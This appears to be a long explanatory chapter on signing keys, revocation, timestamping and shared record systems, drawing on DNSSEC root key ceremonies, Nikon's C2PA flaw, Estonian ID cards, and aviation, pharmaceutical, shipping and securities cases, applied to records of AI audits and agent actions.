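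Anthropic's ledger deals with this by releasing details on a schedule. At first, an entry shows only the hash and date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw, and readers can check the published details against the hash. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with a label, so Anthropic cannot remove its mistakes unnoticed. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, although Anthropic had hired those firms.

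The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Someone who wanted to prove when Anthropic knew about a flaw would need a saved copy of the page. Registering each hash in a witnessed log would give later readers an independent date.

The disclosure schedule for an evaluation report would need to be in the log from the start, or the developer could keep postponing publication. The result could be published when the model is released, and the questions could follow when the laboratory stops using them. An independent custodian could hold the salts and the encrypted fields, and publish them on time even if the developer objected. Some answers, such as working instructions for a weapon, will never be safe to publish. The regulator could instead sign a plain-language statement of what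 it read and concluded, but the public would have to take that statement on trust.

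## What happens when a signing key is stolen or goes out of date?

The public can trust a regulator's signed statement only while nobody else can sign as the regulator. The same applies to the laboratory that signs a report, the operator that signs a checkpoint, the witnesses that countersign it, and the chip manufacturer whose key authenticates an enclave. Anyone who steals one of these private keys can produce signatures that pass every check. Adding witnesses or auditors increases the number of keys a forger needs, but somebody still has to guard each one.

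Organisations usually keep important keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs internally and never releases the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but anyone who can switch the device on can use it to sign a false report.

### Guarding the internet's root key

Resolvers such as Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 look up website addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS). An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that resolvers can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain that ends in a single root key, and every resolver that checks them stores that key's public half.

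ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, normally uses the root key only at four ceremonies a year. Each one authorises three months of the daily signing done by Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists the minimum attendance:

- An administrator carries out a written script, and an internal witness records any departure from it. Each has a deputy.
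- Two controllers open the safes. One safe holds the hardware modules and the other holds the smartcards that activate them.
- Three of seven crypto officers, who are outside volunteers, provide access to the smartcards.
- An external auditor and a representative of Verisign observe, alongside operations staff.

Members of the public can also attend. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the script and the audit footage.

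IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. It also sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. Because the PIN is published, it adds no protection, and security depends on the safes, the officers and the observers.

### The arithmetic of three out of seven

Under a three-of-seven rule, a thief needs three credentials, and the owners can still sign after losing four. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each credential, independently of the others. The chance of obtaining at least three is:

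1 − 0.95^7 − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95^6 − 21 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^5 ≈ 0.38%

If each holder also has a 5% chance of losing their credential, the chance of losing at least five, which would prevent signing, is:

21 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^2 + 7 × 0.05^6 × 0.95 + 0.05^7 ≈ 0.0006%

| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the owners cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | 5% | 5% |
| Three of seven | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
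| Five of seven | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

ICANN divides control over both routine signing and backup recovery. Three of seven officers can activate the hardware security modules for routine signing. The key that protects the backups is split among seven outside holders, and five of them must combine their shares to rebuild it. Each holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share.

These figures assume independence, an assumption that failed twice in 2020. ICANN had to postpone the February ceremony because staff could not open a safe (The Register, 2020). Then the pandemic stopped every officer from travelling. ICANN's *Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19* explains that staff near Los Angeles took custody of the officers' credentials for the April ceremony, while the officers watched online. According to Kühne, four officers handed theirs over, so ICANN's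 staff held one more credential than they needed to sign without any outsider. Tamper-evident bags and the live broadcast made misuse easier to detect, but the quorum no longer prevented it.

At that ceremony, ICANN signed nine months of material instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony that year. An AI auditor could likewise prepare for emergencies by signing authorisations in advance, but it would then have to guard those as carefully as the key.

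### Changing the root key in October 2026

Even keys that nobody has stolen need replacing, because hardware ages and methods of attack improve. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe how their employers, ICANN and Verisign, prepared for the second change of the root key. ICANN had planned to change it every three years, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. ICANN then abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the modules that held it.

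ICANN generated the replacement in 2024 and published it in January 2025, signed by the old key. A resolver that sees a new key with a valid signature for 30 days can add it to its trusted list automatically. A thief with the old key could also introduce a new one, so the wait gives the real owner time to notice and revoke it. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their settings had the new key.

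The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN reported that it had gone as planned but had affected some systems, according to the Japanese domain registry JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, traced one of the failures to a home router whose latest official firmware, from August 2026, trusted only the old key. The router rejected valid answers for the addresses that hosted Reddit's images, so the site's main page loaded without them. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also mentions an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers stopped delivering some email.

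These systems failed despite 21 months' notice. If an AI auditor changed its key, a hospital with outdated software would reject genuine reports in the same way, and its staff might then switch the check off.

### How do people learn that a key is no longer safe?

The authority that certified a stolen key can revoke the certificate, but relying parties have to find out about the revocation separately. They can download a list of revoked certificates or ask the authority about a single one. (When the authority itself is at fault, as DigiNotar was, software makers can stop trusting all of its certificates.)

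When a web browser asks an authority whether a site's certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it has traditionally loaded the page anyway. Authorities' servers sometimes fail, and the login pages of hotel networks block outside queries, so refusing to load the page would cut people off from working websites. But an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the query too, so the check fails when it matters most. The query also tells the authority which websites a person visits. Chrome and Firefox now rely mainly on compressed lists of revoked certificates downloaded in advance, and Let's Encrypt closed its query service in August 2025.

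Short-lived certificates are another option. If a certificate expires after six days, a thief can use the key for at most six days unless someone renews the certificate.

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system can wait a day to find out whether a signing key is still valid, so its software should treat a missing answer as a failed check. An AI agent that needs permission for a payment within a second may not be able to wait. For agents, short-lived permissions are safer than a check that an attacker can block.

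### Which signatures came before the theft?

When a key is revoked, verifiers must decide whether to still trust everything signed with it earlier. The date inside a report does not prove when it was signed, because the signer writes that date, so a thief who steals a key in June can sign a report dated March.

A witnessed log provides a date that the thief doesn't control. If the log already contained the report in a checkpoint that witnesses cosigned in March, somebody signed it by March. Suppose the theft could not have happened before time T, and the log first included the report at time L:

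- if L < T, the signature predates the theft and remains good;
- if L ≥ T, the report needs further evidence.

A genuine report signed in March but registered in July falls into the second group, so auditors have good reason to register reports promptly. The revocation notice should also give T, because owners often discover a theft weeks later. If it gave only the date of discovery, forgeries from those weeks would look valid.

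### Nikon's camera signs an AI-generated pug

Nikon launched an authenticity service for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. The camera signed each photograph using the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, so viewers could check where it came from. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw and suspended the service.

The photographer Adam Horshack found a way to use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get round the check. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he first obtained a valid signature on an image from an uncertified camera. He later put an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw file format, and his Z6 III signed an exact copy of it, so he did not need to steal the key. Nikon's earlier authentication system had failed in the more familiar way. Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication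 System Cracked* reported that researchers could extract the private key from the camera.

About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Its email did not say how many cameras or photographs this affected. Genuine photographs lost their proof of origin along with the fakes. Reliable dates could not have preserved that proof, because the flaw had existed since the launch.

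Revocation also did not take effect everywhere. A camera could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service. The available verification tools did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pug picture. When he turned that check on, they rejected it. He thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of one tool to change its default setting.

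The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The list of changes in the camera's October 2026 firmware does not mention the service.

### Estonia's weak identity cards

Estonians use the chip on their identity card to log in to public services and to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by Infineon generated weak keys. About 750,000 Estonian cards contained these chips.

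An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q. The public key includes their product, and security depends on nobody being able to work out p and q from it. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software used only numbers of this form:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed product of small primes, so only k and a were secret. For the 2,048-bit keys on the cards, k and a together left about 300 bits of uncertainty in each 1,024-bit prime. An attacker could use this structure to recover the private key from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that recovering one key would take up to 141 years on a single processor core and cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. The same work would take about seven weeks on a thousand cores.

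The researchers told Estonia's authorities on 30 August, and the government announced the problem on 5 September. It also closed the public directory of cardholders' keys, since those keys were all an attacker needed. Hiding the keys would not be possible with a transparency log that published every signer's key.

The government kept the cards working while engineers prepared a repair. The cards also supported elliptic-curve keys, which did not depend on the faulty software, so owners could replace their keys online or at a police office. Remote updates began in late October. On the night of 3 November, 65 days after the warning, the government suspended the certificates on cards that still had weak keys. Their owners had until the end of March 2018 to update them.

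Signatures made before the suspension remained valid, and the authorities knew of no one who had exploited the flaw. Estonian signed documents include a dated confirmation from the certificate authority that the certificate was valid at the time. A forger would have had to request this confirmation, and the request would have left a trace. Estonia therefore had much better evidence than Nikon, although that evidence could not rule out a secret attack before the researchers discovered the flaw.

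### An auditor with 600 signed evaluations

Suppose an auditor has signed 600 AI evaluations over two years, about 25 a month. On 1 July it discovers that someone has copied its key. It can show that nobody else had access to the key before 1 June.

If the auditor had registered each report in a witnessed log when signing it, 575 reports would be safe. It would only need to compare the June entries with its own files and sign the genuine ones again with a new key. Without dates recorded by an outside party, all 600 would be in doubt. The auditor could sign its stored copies again, but readers would have to trust that it hadn't altered any embarrassing reports to look better. It might be unable to repeat the tests if the developers had withdrawn the models.

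Hospitals also have to require a receipt, so that a thief would have to register any forgery. The auditor could then spot it, as website owners spot false certificates.

An auditor that regretted approving a dangerous model in April could also disown the approval by falsely claiming that someone had stolen its key in March. A public log makes a report hard to deny only if people accept that the auditor controlled the key when the report was signed. A regulator or an outside investigator should therefore determine the date of the theft, and the log should hold the notice of theft and the evidence for it.

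The auditor can limit the damage in advance by splitting signing between two keys, as DNSSEC does. It would keep a master key offline under a three-of-seven rule and use it once a month to authorise a new working key. A thief who copied a working key could then sign for a month at most. A thief could still submit false reports through the auditor's own computer without copying the key, much as Horshack used his camera, so a second member of staff should approve each report from a separate computer.

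### Records that must last for decades

A court might need one of those evaluations 20 years later, when the certificate has expired and computers may be able to break the signature scheme. Anyone who had stolen the key or broken the scheme could then forge a report with an old date. Hash-linked timestamping protects against this because its proof of age doesn't depend on anyone keeping a key secret for 20 years.

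Estonia has used a system of this kind, called KSI, in state registers since 2012. The Estonian company Guardtime developed it. It works as follows:

1. The register sends a hash of a record.
2. KSI combines all the hashes it receives in the same second into a Merkle tree.
3. It adds the root of that tree to a second tree, the calendar, which has one entry for every second since the start of 1970.
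4. It returns the hashes that link the record to the calendar's root.
5. At intervals, Guardtime prints the calendar's root in newspapers such as the *Financial Times*.

The calendar has about 1.8 billion entries, so a proof through it needs at most 31 hashes. If a million records arrived in the same second, the first tree would add 20:

(20 + 31) × 32 bytes = 1,632 bytes

Anyone can recompute the path and compare the result with the root printed in an old newspaper in a library. To backdate a report, a forger would have to break the hash function or replace every surviving copy of the newspaper. But until the next root is printed, the proof relies on an ordinary signature from the service.

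Hash functions can weaken too, so archives have to renew their evidence. If only the signature on an old timestamp is at risk, the archive can obtain a new timestamp over the old one. If the hash function is at risk, the archive must hash the whole report again with a stronger function, together with the old signature, certificates and timestamps, and then timestamp the result. The archive must renew the evidence before anyone can break the old method, because after that nobody could tell whether it had renewed a genuine report or a forgery. The second kind of renewal requires the full report, so a log that stored only hashes could not do it.

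### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones for RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, the main kinds of signature in use today. Hash functions such as SHA-256 would be much less vulnerable, so Merkle trees could remain in use with a different kind of signature on their roots. The internet's root key will take longer to become quantum-resistant, because its planned replacement is also vulnerable. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029.

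ML-DSA-44, a replacement that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, has much larger signatures:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Checkpoint signatures from an operator and seven witnesses | 512 bytes | 19,360 bytes |
| Signatures on a billion agent actions | 64 gigabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

The new signature is about 38 times as long. The extra 2,356 bytes hardly matter for a sixty-page evaluation report, but the signatures for a billion agent actions a day would take up more space than the 2 terabytes of records in the earlier estimate. If operators signed actions in bundles of 100, the signatures would take up about 24 gigabytes a day.

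Merkle tree certificates, a design that Google and Cloudflare began testing for websites in 2025, save space in a similar way. In an ordinary secure connection, the website typically sends five signatures and two public keys, including the signed timestamps from certificate logs. With ML-DSA-44, that would come to:

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

Under the new design, the certificate authority puts its certificates in a Merkle tree and signs the root once for the whole batch. Browsers download the signed roots in the background. The website then sends one signature to prove that it holds its private key, one public key, and an inclusion proof. With a million certificates in the tree, the proof is 20 hashes long, and the total is:

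2,420 + 1,312 + 20 × 32 = 4,372 bytes

That is 70% less. A browser that has not yet downloaded the root needs a larger certificate with its own signatures, so the saving depends on browsers updating regularly. AI agents could use the same method to prove that a bank has authorised them to make payments. A supplier dealing with thousands of agents a day could download the bank's latest root every hour, and each agent would then send the supplier only a short proof.

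## What happened when aviation, pharmaceuticals, shipping and securities tried shared records?

Compact proofs are useful only if banks, suppliers and AI companies agree to issue and check them. Several older industries have tried to get competing companies to rely on one another's records, and most of their problems had little to do with cryptography.

| Case | What the record had to prove | Who kept it | Who had to take part |
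|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft parts | That a part was airworthy | Sellers and buyers, as a document that travelled with the part | Sellers had to supply a certificate |
| US medicines | Where each package came from | Each company in the supply chain | All of them by law, with many exemptions |
| TradeLens | Where a container was and what its documents contained | Shipping lines, on a permissioned ledger | Nobody |
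| Australian share settlement | Who owned which shares | The stock exchange | Every firm that settled trades there |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | How each US share or options order was placed, changed and carried out | The exchanges jointly, in one database | Exchanges and brokers, by regulation |

### Forged certificates for engine parts

An aircraft engine part comes with an Authorised Release Certificate, which confirms that it is airworthy. Between January 2019 and July 2023, the British dealer AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

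The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, worked from home in Surrey. He altered genuine certificates on his computer, wrote false shipping memos suggesting he had bought from manufacturers such as Safran, and emailed customers under the names of invented managers. The certificates falsely described parts as new or overhauled, according to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence*.

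The fraud ended when an airline asked Safran about one part and Safran recognised the certificate as a fake. Regulators in Britain, the US and the EU issued alerts about everything AOG had sold, and airlines around the world had to ground planes. AOG's customers had paid £6.9 million for the parts, but airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million. In February 2026, a court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison.

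Safran could have exposed AOG at any time in those four and a half years, if a customer had asked. But the average part cost only about £115, so buyers had little reason to spend an hour confirming each one. A few random checks would have been enough. If buyers had asked the supposed issuer about one part in a thousand, the chance of catching AOG within its first 3,000 sales would have been:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

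AOG sold many parts in bulk, and parts in one batch may share a certificate, so in practice it might have taken longer.

Digital signatures would have made the check automatic, because Zamora's edits would have invalidated them. But a dealer could still buy one genuine part and attach copies of its signed certificate to a hundred worn ones. To catch that, manufacturers would have to number each part, and buyers would have to record who held it. US law requires something close to this for medicines.

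### Tracing every package of medicine

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law in November 2013 (Faegre Drinker's *FDA Grants Small Dispensers More Time but Nobody Else*). It requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to trace each package of medicine electronically. Each seller passes data about the package to the buyer, and there is no national database, so thousands of companies need systems that can read one another's messages.

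Companies had ten years to prepare for package-level tracing, which was due to start in November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) postponed it after hearing from pharmacy organisations (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*). As the new date of November 2024 approached, the FDA granted further exemptions, with different deadlines for manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and pharmacies (National Law Review). The FDA explained in a letter that companies needed more time to deal with problems in their electronic data, and that medicines had to keep reaching patients.

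Small pharmacies have the longest exemption, which the FDA extended in August 2026 to 27 November 2027, 14 years after the law passed. It covers any pharmacy whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians, and pharmacies can use it without notifying the FDA (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA extends pharmacy drug-tracking exemptions through 2027*). Small pharmacies have fewer resources to build or adopt the necessary systems (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026), and the FDA is using the extra time to assess their difficulties. Meanwhile, small pharmacies remain the weakest part of the tracing system, even though they are the last place where anyone could stop a fake drug before it reaches a patient.

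Some companies proposed a blockchain as the common system. MediLedger, a permissioned ledger for the drug industry, took part in an FDA pilot programme that ended in 2020. It used zero-knowledge proofs to let a wholesaler show that it owned a package without revealing its sales to competitors. This addressed a worry about sharing data, but not the causes of the delays. A ledger would not correct a wrong serial number, and a small pharmacy would still need the equipment and software to use it.

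### TradeLens and the shipping lines

More than 40 organisations may exchange documents about one shipment, often on paper. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. Some customs offices accept only stamps in black ink, so if the brewer uses blue, its container sits in port at $150 a day until a corrected document arrives by post.

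Maersk, then the world's largest container line, and IBM announced TradeLens in 2018 to replace this paperwork. Shipping lines could run their own nodes on its permissioned ledger. The ledger held only hashes of sensitive documents, and each line had a separate channel that hid its customers' data from competitors.

Competitors still asked why they should join a platform that IBM had built for Maersk. Maersk put it into a subsidiary with separate staff and systems, and set up an advisory board of customers. An industry analyst told Jovanovic and colleagues that if the other lines had vetoes, some would block further development once they had what they wanted, as had happened at an earlier joint venture called INTTRA. But the analyst said the others would stay away if Maersk and IBM kept control.

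MSC and CMA CGM finished connecting their systems to TradeLens in October 2020 and became validators of its ledger, according to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020). Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express followed in 2021 (IBM (2021)), which brought five of the six largest shipping lines onto the platform. Maersk and IBM nevertheless closed it in November 2022. Maersk (2022) said the technology was viable but that "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", and that TradeLens had missed its financial targets.

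Outsiders disagree about why TradeLens closed. Bertrand Chen, who runs the competing platform GSBN, says that partners saw TradeLens as Maersk's product and feared for their data (CoinGeek's *China, Hong Kong take the lead in blockchain logistics*). Chen has an interest in this explanation, because GSBN gives its eight members equal votes. But Najati, in an academic study of the failure, also found unclear governance and worries about confidentiality. Javier Gallardo, who runs the Port of Barcelona's data-sharing system, says TradeLens closed because customers wanted tracing but would not pay what it charged (PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*). ABI Research saw the closure as a sign that Maersk was unwilling to keep funding the platform.

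Distrust slowed recruitment to TradeLens, but the platform closed about a year and a half after the fifth big shipping line joined, which suggests it had other problems too. Several customs authorities still demanded original paper, so paying customers could not abandon the old process. Shared ownership might not have saved TradeLens either. The ICC reported that we.trade, a digital trade venture jointly owned by twelve European banks, also failed in 2022.

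Jovanovic and colleagues judged TradeLens's governance effective in a paper published two months before the platform closed. They chose their interviewees partly from companies that were already joining, which may explain why they underestimated the risk of closure.

### The Australian share ledger

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) didn't need to recruit users, because brokers have to use whatever replaces CHESS, the system that settles trades on its market. In December 2017, ASX announced that it would replace CHESS with a distributed ledger, according to EY's *Special Report on CHESS Program External Review*. The blockchain company Digital Asset Holdings was to develop it (The Block's *ASX cancels years-long blockchain settlement and clearing system project* (2022)).

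By August 2022, the launch had slipped another 18 months, to late 2024, and ASX had hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software (iTnews' *ASX halts its blockchain-based core replacement*). Accenture focused mainly on whether the system could handle enough trades and recover from faults, and made 45 recommendations. On 17 November 2022, ASX (2022) announced that it would reconsider the whole project and write off A$245–255 million. Trading firms had spent about another A$100 million preparing for the new system, according to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*.

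ASX's chairman, Damian Roche, cited "significant technology, governance and delivery challenges". Joe Longo, who chaired the securities regulator ASIC, called it "altogether unsatisfactory" that such findings could emerge so late. ASIC and the central bank told ASX to get better at delivering the project (Bragg (2022), in *ASIC and RBA urge ASX to address 'serious deficiencies'*). ASX then commissioned another outside review, in which EY assessed its planning for a second attempt.

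These accounts don't show how much of the failure was due to the ledger. A conventional replacement might also have run late under the same management. But the case for a ledger was weak from the start, because brokers already had to trust ASX to settle their trades. The failure was very expensive, but it didn't stop the market because ASX had kept the old system running.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

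The largest of these systems, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), is a central database that tracks every order in US shares and options from start to finish. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators had to reconstruct events from separate records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2012 with a rule requiring exchanges to build the CAT. Exchanges and brokers both report to it, so if a broker leaves out an order that reached an exchange, the exchange's report will have no match.

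Markets Media reported before its completion that the CAT would take in about 58 billion records a day. That is 58 times the billion daily agent actions considered earlier. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts cloud hosting at $18.7 million for the second quarter, which had 62 trading days. With 58,000 million records a day, the cost of hosting would be:

$18,700,000 / (62 × 58,000) ≈ $5.20 per million records

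At that rate, a billion agent actions a day would cost about $5,200 a day, or $1.9 million a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on a forecast of volume, but it suggests a regulator could afford a central database of agent actions.

The total cost to the industry is much higher, because every firm has to prepare and send its data. Senator Mike Crapo told a U.S. Senate hearing that the SEC first estimated $4 billion to launch the system and $2.1 billion a year to maintain it. A later estimate was $2.4 billion to launch and $1.7 billion a year after that (WatersTechnology's *CAT Concerns*). The CAT's annual running cost has grown well beyond what the SEC expected in 2016, partly because trading volumes rose, according to the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

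The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay. In 2023, the SEC approved a scheme that let the exchanges pass all their CAT costs on to their members, mainly brokers, while keeping control of the system. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, partly for that reason (National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025)), but left the database intact (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025)). The SEC approved a new scheme on 16 March 2026, and the American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it eight days later. Twelve members of Congress backed the challenge in a court brief (*Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026)).

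The other dispute was over privacy. The association's president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to hackers and warrantless surveillance (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A data lapse at the SEC strengthened the critics' case. In 2026, the SEC permanently ended the requirement that firms report personally identifiable information to the CAT. This and other changes over the previous year had cut projected running costs by more than $100 million a year, according to an SEC statement reposted by regalert.today.

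On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and funding it with money from Congress. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that Nasdaq, Citadel and the main brokers' association had supported public funding. The campaign group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure the money first (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system*, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

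The proposal also includes a rule that would suit agent logs. Firms would have to keep most of the clocks that timestamp trades within 50 milliseconds of federal time, check them before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for three years. A firm would find it harder to blame a false timestamp on a slow clock, especially when the other side of the trade has reported its own time.

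### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Legal requirements got organisations to take part in shared records but did not ensure that the systems succeeded. Firms were required to report data to the CAT, while TradeLens was voluntary and spent years recruiting participants. But Australian brokers had no alternative to ASX's system, and it still failed. Small US pharmacies have been subject to a tracing law since 2013 but have not yet had to meet its main requirement. A regulator will not enforce a deadline if doing so would keep medicines from patients. An AI regulator would face the same pressure not to enforce its rules if a hospital's only diagnostic system lacked a valid record.

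Funding caused trouble even where the technology worked. TradeLens could not earn enough from its users, and disputes over the CAT's costs have gone to court. But ASX's project failed even though ASX could afford to write off about A$250 million. Poor software design is a strong explanation only in the ASX case. Incompatible or faulty data delayed medicine tracing, and TradeLens had set out to solve the same problem in shipping.

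Rivals' reluctance mattered most where one competitor owned the platform. Joint control by the supervised companies had a different flaw at the CAT, where the exchanges could pass the costs on to others. Five prominent cases are too few to rank these causes with confidence. But none of the five systems ran into trouble because someone rewrote its stored records, which is the main attack that witnesses and consensus prevent. AOG, for example, forged its documents before anyone filed them.

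### Where AI differs

Zhu found only twelve developers with published safety frameworks. A regulator could connect them to a log individually and test the data before any deadline, which the FDA could not do with every pharmacy. But a single refusal would leave a large gap, and if one developer ran the log, the others would object for the same reason Maersk's competitors did. Far more organisations use AI, and small clinics or firms running agents may struggle with record-keeping, as small pharmacies have. If regulators exempted them, many of the actions that affect people would go unrecorded.

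AI products also change much faster. ASX spent five years trying to replace a system whose basic job stayed the same, while a developer may release several models in one year. A law that fixed the format of an evaluation report in detail could be out of date before the software was ready. The issuer's identity, the model's hash and the date are safer to standardise because they don't depend on which tests are in use.

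The hardest difference is that experts disagree about AI tests. Safran could say with authority that a certificate was fake. A laboratory could do the same for a forged evaluation report, and an automatic check with the laboratory would give hospitals the protection that AOG's customers lacked. But if two laboratories signed genuine reports with very different failure rates for the same model, nobody would have the manufacturer's authority to say which was right.

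## Who decides which auditors and log operators count?

If two laboratories report different failure rates for the same model, a hospital first needs to know whether both were qualified to test it. Its software can confirm which key signed each report, but somebody has to supply the list of keys that belong to qualified laboratories. Somebody has to make this choice even when the software is open source. Anyone can read and change the code of the Firefox browser, but its developer, Mozilla, picks the certificate authorities it accepts. Users can edit that list, but hardly any do. Whoever writes the default list for AI records would likewise make that choice for most hospitals.

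### How a hospital learns whose key it is

In a certificate hierarchy, the hospital's software stores the public key of a root authority, such as a national accreditation body. The root authority signs a certificate for each laboratory it approves, or lets regional bodies do so. The software follows the signatures from the report to the laboratory and up to the root. The hospital needs to store only one key, but it has to trust every body below the root that can sign certificates.

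A trust list puts the approvals in a single signed file. The file gives each laboratory's key, the tests it may perform, and whether its approval is current, suspended or withdrawn. If the list keeps past entries with their dates, the hospital can also check whether a laboratory held approval when it signed an old report.

A decentralised identifier is a name that anyone can create without permission. It leads to a document, often on a website or a blockchain, that lists the holder's current public keys. Because the identifier does not show that its holder is competent, the laboratory also needs a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about the holder. For example, an accreditation body might state that the laboratory may test models for biological risks until 2028. The hospital checks the report against the laboratory's key and the credential against the accreditation body's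 key, then looks up whether the body has withdrawn the credential.

All these methods start from a key that the hospital or its software supplier chose to trust. A decentralised identifier lets the laboratory keep its name when it changes keys or suppliers, but the hospital still has to decide whose credentials to accept. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products issue and check AI agents' identities with incompatible credential formats and different trusted roots, so a credential that works with one bank's software may not work with another's.

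### One attacker with many identities

A system could try to avoid choosing by admitting everyone and following the majority. But one actor can then create many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a log has ten honest witnesses, anyone can become a witness, and readers require signatures from at least 70% of them. If an attacker adds seven witnesses, the total rises to 17 and the threshold to 12. The dishonest seven sign two versions of the log, and the operator shows each version to five of the honest witnesses:

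7 + 5 = 12 signatures on each version

An attacker needs only seven cheap servers to create a split view, and identities for AI agents cost even less. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run many copies of one model at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying each copy to particular hardware.

An entry fee or deposit makes fake identities more expensive but, as with TRUST's staked auditors, favours whoever has the most money. The body that admits witnesses also has to check who owns each applicant, not just that it is a registered company, because one owner can register ten companies. Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, already requires privately held large AI developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. A similar rule for witnesses would have revealed that Sigsum's three witnesses had a common parent.

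### How browser makers admit and remove organisations

On the web, browser makers choose both the certificate authorities and the logs. Authorities must pass regular outside audits. Logs need no formal audit because, as McPherrin explains, outsiders can check a log's availability and correctness by observing it. Browser makers mainly want log operators that seem likely to stay in service. For AI records, auditors should likewise face much stricter admission rules than log operators, because a false audit report is harder to spot than a faulty log.

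Browser makers have twice removed very large certificate authorities. In 2017, Google concluded that Symantec had let outside firms issue certificates without proper supervision. During 2018, Chrome stopped trusting first Symantec's older certificates and then nearly all the rest. Many had not expired, but website owners had to replace them or lose visitors. Symantec had by then sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which says it helped thousands of customers through the change.

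Entrust's removal was gentler. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traced its problems with Mozilla and other browser programmes back to 2020. Google announced the decision on 27 June 2024 and applied it to certificates issued from 12 November. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so website owners had time to find another supplier. Chrome used the logs' signed timestamps, which Entrust could not backdate, to tell old certificates from new ones. A regulator could phase out a disgraced AI auditor in the same way, using the dates on log receipts.

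Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Entrust had no independent tribunal to appeal to. Google decided what Chrome would accept, although it also runs a certificate authority and several logs. In 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, so both removals ended with a large competitor taking over the customers.

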